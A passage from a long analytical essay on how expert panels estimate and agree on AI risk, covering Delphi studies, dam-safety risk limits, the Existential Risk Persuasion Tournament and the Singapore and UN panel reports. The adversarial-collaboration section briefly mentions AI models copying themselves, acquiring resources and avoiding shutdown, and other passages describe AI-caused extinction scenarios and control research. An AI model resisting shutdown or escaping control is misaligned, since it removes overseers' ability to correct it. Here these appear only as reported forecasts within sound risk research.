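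The first draft covered malicious uses of dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons. The main change in the revision was to add harms that can build up gradually, such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses from automation. Participants had argued that the most likely harms would come from the cumulative effect of AI in important areas of life. A fixed questionnaire makes this kind of contribution difficult, because respondents can rate only the items listed.

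The revised definition of intolerable risk covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Whether a change in values is unwelcome depends on whose values they are, so applying this part of the definition requires settling a political question first. It is also hard to say what probability of such a change would be intolerable, since societies change their norms all the time.

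Raman and colleagues make seven main recommendations to developers and governments:

- leave a margin of safety for errors in estimates and safeguards;
- test dangerous capabilities, including how they interact with one another and with other models;
- judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with a suitable base case;
- quantify how likely and how large each harm is;
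- add qualitative assessments of impact;
- decide which combinations of likelihood and severity are intolerable, allowing for uncertainty;
- set thresholds through deliberation among many stakeholders, with incentives to comply.

The recommendation about base cases resembles the use of baselines in the cyber models. It also requires choosing what to compare a new model with. A new model may greatly increase the risk of a cyberattack compared with a world without AI, but add almost nothing compared with models already on the market. If each new model is compared only with the last one, many small increases can add up to a large risk without any model crossing the threshold.

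A regulator could set a numerical margin of safety. If it would accept a 1% chance of some harm but thinks that estimates may be ten times too low, it could require action at an estimate of 0.1%. The 1% is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, and the factor of ten is a judgement about the quality of the estimates. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds for some outcomes, but say that they do not explicitly draw red lines or provide definitive estimates of likelihood. They describe the work as a starting point for others and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

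The paper also states that participants do not necessarily endorse its recommendations. The list of names therefore shows who was consulted, but not how many participants would have supported any one recommendation. Some participants worked at AI companies and may have wanted to improve a text they expected to disagree with.

The exercises also drew on overlapping groups of people. Four of the five Berkeley authors also co-wrote the 272-expert study, as did at least four of the 54 people who let Schuett and colleagues name them as respondents. Conclusions that these publications share, for instance that outsiders should have a say in thresholds, therefore partly reflect the views of the same people.

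### From 10% in five years to "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues go further than either of these exercises. They argue that under many risk-governance frameworks a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and would probably trigger compulsory measures. In their conclusion they write "most" frameworks instead of "many". Elsewhere, though, they call the 10% figure only a reference level.

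The two statements are compatible if the panel supplied only the estimate and the limit came from elsewhere. The questionnaire did not ask what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. The limit comes from the dam guidelines of the Bureau of Reclamation, which owns dams in the western United States, and from an account of the US Army Corps of Engineers' dam guidelines. The two agencies use the same basic limits, so the claim about "many frameworks" is based on essentially one standard.

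Dam engineers work with yearly probabilities, so the first step is to convert the panel's five-year figure. A 10% chance of catastrophe over five years leaves a 90% chance of avoiding one. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each year is 0.9^(1/5), or about 0.979, which makes the yearly risk about 2.1%. If AI systems become more dangerous as they improve, the risk would be lower than this at first and higher later.

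The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) compare the yearly chance that a dam fails with a limit that depends on how many people could die. For up to 10 deaths, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, it is 0.001 divided by the number of deaths, so a failure that could kill 100 people has a limit of 1 in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths or more, it stays at 1 in a million. A catastrophe that kills more than a million people falls in this last range, although the agencies' charts stop at 10,000 deaths.

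The table compares several five-year estimates with the two ends of the dam scale.

| Chance over five years | Chance per year | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 | Multiple of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5% (the panel's highest estimate) | 4.7% | about 470 | about 47,000 |
| 10% | 2.1% | about 210 | about 21,000 |
| 1% (experts overestimate tenfold) | 0.2% | about 20 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1% (experts overestimate a hundredfold) | 0.02% | about 2 | about 200 |

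If the experts overestimated the risk tenfold, it would still be far above the dam limits. Their estimates would have to be about 200 times too high for the risk to meet the looser limit, and about 20,000 times too high for it to meet the stricter one. But a tenfold error would overturn the study's headline finding, because the highest estimate would fall from 21.5% to about 2% and none of the 24 risks would reach 10%.

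### What the dam limits can and cannot support

The dam limits cover only deaths, whereas the panel's catastrophes also include financial and intangible harms. Nobody knows how much of the 10% comes from each kind of harm. Even if 95% of it came from financial and intangible harms without mass deaths, the chance of a million deaths would be 0.5% over five years, or about 0.1% a year, which is still about 1,000 times the strict limit. The comparison with dams therefore holds for risks that could plausibly kill on this scale, such as weapons, but it offers no guidance for risks whose catastrophes are almost all financial, such as fraud.

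The units also differ, because the Bureau of Reclamation applies its limits to each facility, while the panel estimated the harm from a type of risk across all AI systems in the world. The agency is responsible for 360 dams and dikes. If each were a separate facility with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 3.5% a year, higher than the 2.1% for AI. For failures that could kill thousands, the limit is 1 in a million per facility, so the combined limit would be only about 0.04% a year. A 2.1% yearly chance of a million deaths would be more than 50 times that combined limit.

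A harder problem is the reasoning behind the dam limits. The Bureau of Reclamation defends its limit of 1 in 10,000 by noting that the average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying in a given year from any cause. The limit is 90 times lower, so living below a dam that meets it adds little to a person's risk. This argument is about the risk to individuals, and applied to AI it would support the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe killed one million of the world's eight billion people, a 2.1% yearly chance of it would give a randomly chosen person about a 1 in 380,000 chance of dying from it each year, well below 1 in 10,000.

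The case for calling the AI risk intolerable therefore depends on a second principle, that a disaster that kills many people at once deserves a stricter limit than the risk to each person would justify. The dam agencies accept this principle, and most people probably would too, but how much stricter the limit should be is a value judgement. The bureau stops lowering its limit at 1 in a million partly because spending more on dams that are already very safe would take money from more dangerous ones. That reason is about an agency's budget and doesn't show what chance of an AI catastrophe people should accept.

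The bureau also warns against using its limits as Saeri and colleagues do. Its guidelines state that they make no broader claim about what level of risk society is or should be willing to accept. Exceeding a limit does not automatically trigger action. Engineers must write a case that combines the estimate with the dam's design, condition and performance, and they may decide against further action for now even if the estimate is above the limit. Bureau of Reclamation training slides show the two agencies' charts together. Above its line, the bureau sees "increasing justification" to reduce or better understand the risk, while the Army Corps calls the risks unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances, which is closer to Saeri and colleagues' reading.

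The bureau also considers how confident its engineers are in an estimate. When they have little confidence, their first step should be to learn more. They usually reserve the most urgent rating for dams with extremely high risks, high confidence and direct evidence of a developing failure. Like Saeri and colleagues' panel, the bureau relies on expert judgement for its probabilities, but its experts break each possible failure into a sequence of events at a particular site. The panel gave a single set of probabilities for a whole category of harm. Under the bureau's procedure, a high but poorly supported estimate would be a stronger reason to investigate quickly than to take permanent measures. But where an investigation takes years and the systems change every few months, waiting for better estimates has a drawback that dam engineers seldom face.

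The argument thus combines an estimate from the panel, an assumption about how risk is spread over five years and a value judgement borrowed from dam safety. The borrowed judgement is the weakest part. Respondents to the Oxford survey were also cautious about such borrowing, giving 0.61 to basing risk thresholds on those from other industries but 0.82 to the statement that such thresholds might not apply to AI. Someone who accepts the dam standard should find the AI risk intolerable even after a large correction for worried experts, but someone who thinks AI's benefits justify far more risk than a reservoir's do would reject the conclusion without disputing the panel's estimates.

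A Delphi study could ask panellists directly how much risk they would accept. The organisers would have to specify the harm and the benefits lost by avoiding it, and collect each panellist's limit separately from their estimate of the risk. They would also need separate limits for deaths and financial losses, which Schuett and colleagues' respondents favoured (1.22). Choosing the panel would be harder. The respondents preferred that panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people set thresholds (1.08), but of six possible sources of advice they gave the public the lowest score (0.66). A panel of specialists alone could report how much risk specialists would accept, but little about how much the public would, even though the public would bear much of the risk.

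## Expert exchange without convergence: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Feedback nearly always brings the answers of a Delphi panel closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, run by the economist Ezra Karger with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, gave specialists and superforecasters four months to argue about threats to humanity, with bonuses for persuasive arguments, and the two groups hardly changed their views. The institute then asked 22 people with opposite views on AI to spend 50 to 100 hours each working through their disagreement, and their views hardly changed either.

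### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Karger says in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered anything from annoyance to human extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000.

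Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone on 59 questions. The organisers then placed them in online groups, with superforecasters and experts kept separate. Next, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the mixed teams debated the questions again before everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Teams also wrote up the main arguments their members had made. The fourth and last stage closed on 31 October 2022. Forecasts stayed individual throughout, so team members could still disagree as much at the end as they had at the start.

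The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. For questions about dates after 2030, they measured accuracy by how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring, so participants earned nothing directly for being right on those questions. Some evidence links reciprocal scoring to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

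### Who finished

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified machine-written comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes the published version's count of 111 people who completed all four stages (72 superforecasters and 39 experts). A reader of the institute's announcement put dropout at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. These completion counts and dropout rates are consistent only if the tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, so Hadshar's two figures are probably reversed.

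Losing half the experts matters more than losing a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts were already an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat. The organisers acknowledged that the people who signed up might not represent experts in their fields. Specialists willing to spend months debating extinction may take the possibility more seriously than colleagues who declined.

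### The estimates

These are the median forecasts for 2100. The AI row compares specialists in AI with all superforecasters.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters' median estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was several times as high. The all-cause figures are easy to mistake for AI figures, as Karger did in the interview when he gave, from memory, 6% and 1% as the estimates for extinction by AI.

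The groups were further apart on extinction than on catastrophe, so part of their dispute was about whether a disaster would kill nearly everyone. Several teams argued that an AI would struggle to reach remote populations and would have little reason to try. One team pointed out that isolated peoples number about ten thousand, twice the population below which the tournament counted humanity as extinct. Others answered that an AI could design and release a pathogen.

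The absolute numbers are also unreliable because they may depend on the question format. When the institute asked members of the public for extinction risks as odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages, their answers were about six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change a 3% estimate a great deal. The gap between the groups is better evidence than either figure, because both answered the same questions in the same format.

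*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially moved the other group's views in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants changed their minds little. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, describes the original hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge on good estimates.

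### Poor discussion as an explanation

In comments on the institute's announcement, participants gave several practical reasons for the lack of movement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waited more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded from memory. Others' notes often seemed hastily written. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", too many for anyone to get to know. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to examine assumptions, and doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics.

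Karger and colleagues offer the less flattering explanation that participants may have failed to converge because they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, rather than weighing evidence methodically. Looking for confirmation is easier when no outcome can prove them wrong for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

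Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower risk estimates. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted experts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with their colleagues rather than more accurate risk estimates.

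### The adversarial collaboration

The next study removed some of the practical obstacles by giving participants one subject instead of 59 questions. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, the organisers brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger of AI over the next century. The participants formed a concerned group and a sceptical group. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also lists a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

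The concerned group put the risk to humanity from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that after 50 to 100 hours the participants largely understood one another's arguments but had converged very little. Misunderstanding is therefore no longer a good explanation for the gap. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement, though the study can't rule it out, and people chosen for holding opposite views are probably harder to persuade than most.

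The organisers also hoped that the two sides disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years, which events would then settle. They asked participants for questions that would resolve by 2030 and how each answer would change their estimate. The concerned group said it would change its estimate substantially after a war of at least a year between two major powers, which might speed up investment in AI. It would also change its estimate if an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

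Such a conclusion from the evaluator would also raise the sceptics' estimate, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The sceptics should therefore lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%, if the evaluator reaches no such conclusion. Learning the answer to the best question would on average close about one of the 25 percentage points between the two groups. This figure comes from participants' predictions of how they would react, and people may react differently to real events.

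Shared evidence can even widen such a gap. The concerned group's 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and the sceptics' 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. Suppose both groups learn of an event that they agree is ten times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. The odds become 10 to 3 and 10 to 999, so the concerned group should now say 77% and the sceptics 1%. The gap has grown from 25 points to 76, although both groups interpreted the event in the same way.

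### What the disagreement turned on

The two groups' forecasts were closer on some other questions than on their headline estimates. Both expected AI to outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the concerned group putting the probability at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group estimated a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. The sceptics estimated 30%.

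Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. The sceptics' answers imply that most of the risk comes after 2100. A 30% risk spread evenly over 1,000 years would be almost 3% by 2100, far above their 0.1%, though the 1,000-year question covered a wider set of outcomes. The groups may also agree less about powerful AI than their answers suggest. Karger suspects that they pictured different systems when they read the definition, and two people who both say "by 2100" may have dates fifty years apart in mind.

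In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that under this assumption the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. If these answers are a fair guide, disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap. The comparison is rough, since only 21 to 23 experts answered and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

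Some of the remaining gap seems to have little to do with AI. Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is and in whether they expect governments to respond well to danger. Fifty hours on AI would do little to change these general outlooks, which people form over a lifetime.

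*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points towards a simpler cause, unfamiliarity with AI safety research. The AI experts in its survey who were least familiar with the field's ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But if unfamiliarity were the only cause, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration should have become more worried as they learned the arguments. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, and a survey taken once can't show which came first.

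Although superforecasters and experts disagreed about probabilities, both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a catastrophe from nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as one from AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw work on AI as underfunded. The dispute over 3% and 0.38% may therefore matter less than it seems when an official is deciding where to spend the next grant, but it matters much more for a rule that stops development above a fixed level of risk.

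### Comparison with Delphi panels that agree

Published Delphi studies often report agreement after two or three questionnaires, partly because of the scale they use. On a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", most people would probably mark both 0.38% and 3% as "very unlikely", which would count as perfect agreement under a consensus rule. The 272-expert study asked for probabilities instead, and it also found wide disagreement about catastrophe.

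The type of panel also matters. Unlike the students in most Delphi experiments, many people in the tournament had thought about extinction for years, and some had built careers on it. Rowe and Wright expected good arguments to change specialists' minds, but the tournament's experts hardly changed their forecasts, perhaps because they did not think the superforecasters' arguments were good.

The tournament's designers also departed from the Delphi model. In passages that *Deep Analysis* quotes from the journal article, they explain that participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage and saw one another's forecasts earlier than in many Delphi studies. They concede that giving up anonymity may have been a mistake and suggest anonymous judgements at every stage next time. A fully anonymous tournament might well converge more, but Delphi panellists readily move towards a majority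 for reasons unrelated to evidence, so the organisers would still have to show that the converged forecast was more accurate.

Scientists who run experiments together with their opponents give mixed reports on whether it changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of participants described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Some learned under what conditions their own prediction held and under what conditions their opponent's did. The people arguing about AI in 2100 had no experiment to run, so it is less surprising that their views moved little.

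### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions by mid-2025, several of them about AI progress. For four AI benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned in 2022 to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
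| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, as the specialists and forecasters in the later biosecurity survey did, and the superforecasters were further off. This counts in the experts' favour, but less than four separate successes would, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who expected rapid progress would have done better on all of them. The outcomes also measured AI's abilities, whereas the sceptics mainly doubt that those abilities will lead to extinction.

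The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts less accurate on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's members, taken individually, beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

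The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by roughly one standard deviation, even though participants did not have to agree. A panel can therefore gain much of the benefit of combining forecasts and still publish its disagreements.

The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results so far give little reason to prefer either side on extinction.

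These results also reflect opinion in 2022. Participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some may have changed their views considerably since. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, it would be another success for the experts in forecasting the pace of AI, but the sceptics' answers in the adversarial collaboration suggest that it would barely change their estimate of the danger.

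## Consensus by drafting: the Singapore Consensus and the international panel reports

Experts who write a report together have to agree on one text, whereas participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for months and still submitted separate forecasts. Usually a few of the experts write a draft, the others ask for changes, and the drafters revise it until nobody objects strongly enough to hold it up. They all know one another's names, and they negotiate over sentences instead of rating items. The Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and the first report of a United Nations scientific panel were all written in roughly this way.

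### The Singapore Consensus

In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). On 26 April more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on a narrower question, which problems AI safety research should tackle first. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and officials from several governments.

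An eight-member planning committee prepared a draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) from the International AI Safety Report and earlier lists of research priorities. All participants received the draft, which was revised over several rounds in response to their written and spoken comments. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for a Singapore government agency. The final version appeared on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. The paper mentions no vote or rule for settling disputes.

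The text covers three areas of technical research. Risk assessment includes better tests of dangerous capabilities and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without stealing it. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it works as specified. Control means monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. Song and colleagues also look for "areas of mutual interest", in which rivals lose little by sharing results, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. Their first example is carefully defined risk thresholds, though they don't propose a specific one there.

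The committee left out research on AI policy, which removed the questions participants were most likely to disagree on, such as whether governments should license AI companies. Part of the consensus comes from this choice of subject. Participants also used key terms differently, so Song and colleagues included a glossary of how they use each word, without claiming that their definitions are better than others. This let people support the text without first agreeing on what "alignment" means.

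A second meeting in May 2026 followed the same procedure, with participants from 13 countries. The new 14-member steering committee included all eight members of the first committee. The resulting update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), made societal resilience a separate fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as keeping them interruptible.

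Policy research is outside the scope, but Bengio and colleagues write that better methods will not be enough unless AI developers face stronger incentives and are accountable for following best practice. Many participants may agree, but they met to discuss research and risk management, and nobody rated individual statements, so readers can't tell whether this claim had as much support as the research priorities.

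### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after its AI safety summit in November 2023 and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in 2026. According to the UK government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a panel of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advises the chair. Governments can therefore comment formally, but their role is only advisory.

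Under the procedures, the report should explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree and present the debate objectively. If the people working on the report disagree, they should try to reach consensus, and the report can include any dissenting views that remain. The UK government describes the approach as deliberately inclusive and says it highlights areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent".

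A dissenting note in a negotiated report can contain an argument, unlike a low rating in a Delphi study. But the contributor has to object openly and keep objecting while colleagues look for a compromise. A Delphi panellist only has to tick a box, and the organisers count the rating whether or not the panellist defends it. Some contributors to a negotiated report will have decided that a point was not worth further discussion, so the number of dissenting notes is a poor guide to how many people disagree.

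### Forty members and one report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research on AI in a yearly report that informs policy without recommending any. The General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains detailed rules on membership. For example, no more than two of the 40 members may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution has no rule on how members should reach agreement.

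More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to a United Nations account of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still includes two Americans because members serve in a personal capacity. The members elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

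The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. At the launch, Ressa explained how the members had agreed. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, she said that a group of 40 scientists does not drift towards the most alarming claim. "You build toward the center," she said, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

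The disclaimer in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. (Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably a slip for "unanimous".) Any points that some members reject are not a minimum that everyone accepts. The disclaimer is a safer guide than Ressa's summary for journalists because the panel published it as part of the report.

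Her description of a floor also assumes that the worried members were the ones who compromised. Some probably did accept milder wording than they wanted, but sceptics also have to accept stronger wording than they would have written if a text is to move towards the centre. Without a record of members' separate views, nobody outside the panel can tell whether the report expresses more or less concern than its typical member feels.

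The panel presents much of the scientific disagreement as gaps in the evidence. On the economy, for example, it writes that researchers cannot yet say with confidence whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy. It explains that forecasts diverge significantly because forecasters make different assumptions about how widely people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. The explanation is clear, but the passage includes no forecasts, so an official can't tell whether they differ by a little or by a factor of ten.

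A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University criticised the report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They describe a "smoothed broad consensus" and argue that 40 experts from many fields are bound to disagree, and that such a panel's value comes from making those disagreements visible. They want the panel to publish how it handles minority positions and its threshold for consensus. Dignum is not an opponent of the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

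Tucker and colleagues say that the panel's mandate explicitly includes documenting disagreements. The founding resolution doesn't mention disagreements, but the panel describes its mandate that way, so it is fair to judge the report by that standard. The members had about three months, and they have a chance to do better in the first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

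Another of their concerns is that governments might filter the panel's findings. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. According to the United Nations, the AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval. Before the General Assembly settled the design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that an advisory council could review the report and add footnotes, which would have let outsiders object visibly without changing the scientists' text. The General Assembly's resolution creates no such council.

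### Who answers for the text

Drafting lacks the anonymity of a Delphi study, but it lets the public know who endorsed the result. At the UN launch, journalists asked the co-chairs, Ressa and Bengio, why the panel had not recommended an international body to check new models before release. They replied that recommendations would politicise their work.

But names on a report don't show who held which view. Readers of the Singapore Consensus can see that people from OpenAI and Tsinghua University took part, but not which sentences they asked the drafters to change. Disclaimers make individual views even harder to identify. For example, a Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper on the future of international scientific assessments includes a disclaimer that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point". A contributor challenged on any sentence can therefore reply that they did not endorse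 it.

The choice of participants matters as much here as in a Delphi study. The 2026 Singapore text names seven people from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but only four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on both Singapore committees. The Singapore drafters worked from the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites it. Agreement among the three texts is therefore not independent confirmation.

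### How much agreement lies behind a sentence

Bengio and colleagues say they are encouraged by a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities", but give no figure. They also report a "broad expectation in the scientific community" that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, will spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months. A one-page anonymous questionnaire could have shown whether 60% or 95% of the people at the meeting expected this.

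A phrase like "broad consensus" can describe very different patterns of disagreement. Suppose a report contains 200 statements and each of 40 members rejects five. If the rejections are spread evenly, only one member opposes each statement. If they all fall on the same ten statements, half the panel opposes each of those ten. In both cases every member endorses 97.5% of the report and could honestly accept the same disclaimer. Negotiation would probably remove a statement that half the members reject, but one that a quarter of them dislike might well survive.

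Delphi studies must report at least some numbers, though the choice of consensus rule can make agreement look stronger than it is, as the three versions in the 272-expert study showed. When a study publishes its ratings, readers can apply their own rule, which they can't do with a negotiated text because it has no ratings to recount.

### Wording that everyone can accept

Drafters can reach agreed text despite a disagreement by choosing vaguer words. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Both sides of the adversarial collaboration could accept that sentence, because "may" is consistent with both the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%.

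Vague wording also makes negotiated texts hard to compare. In the 2026 Singapore text, Bengio and colleagues write that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". In a report released the same month, the UN panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The two statements don't contradict each other, but the first sounds much more urgent. The difference could reflect the evidence each group emphasised, its members' opinions or the purpose of its text, since the Singapore group wants more funding for safety research and the UN panel wants to inform governments without steering them.

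Delphi items can also be vague, such as "pragmatic mitigations" in the 272-expert study. Panellists in that study couldn't change the phrase, whereas people negotiating a text can insist on a definition.

### What drafting does better

The main advantage of drafting is that participants can change the wording. The European Policy Delphi asked a double question about a new scientific body for AI, which a drafting group would probably have split in two. They can also add a risk that the organisers forgot, or ask for evidence before they accept a claim. If Ressa's account is right, the UN panel's most contested findings had to meet the highest standard of evidence. A Delphi panellist can challenge a claim only in a comment, which the others may not read.

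Drafting also produces a text that includes reasons. An official who learns that 82% of a panel supports secure testing facilities still has to find out what these facilities are and why people want them, and the Singapore documents explain both. Those documents also appeared quickly, while the 272-expert study came out about seven months after its last round.

Governments that will not sign a declaration may still accept a common account of the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment, drawing on the experience of climate change, calls a shared, science-based picture of reality an important first step towards collective action. Ressa said differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the panel's work. Her remark is encouraging but weak evidence about governments, since the panel's members do not represent them and the United States voted against appointing the panel.

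A drafting group could measure agreement without giving up these advantages. Before the last revision, members could privately rate the main statements, and the drafters could print the spread of ratings beside each one. Members who had tired of arguing could still record their doubts this way. The drawback is that a government that disliked a finding could point to the share of the panel that had not supported it.

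## What expert agreement can and cannot establish

People may cite a panel's result to support any of three claims. The first is that the panellists held this view when asked, which requires only that they understood the question and answered honestly. The second is that the view is probably true, which also requires some reason to think that their answers depend on the facts. The third is that the view justifies a rule or threshold, which also requires a judgement about how much harm people should accept and who should pay to prevent it.

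Saeri and colleagues make all three claims within a page. In the conclusion of the 272-expert study, they report the experts' opinion that the chance of catastrophe is above 10% for 18 risks. They then refer to "the sobering extent of these risks", as if the estimates were correct, and write that the findings "point toward urgent, concrete action rather than further delay".

### What the panel thinks

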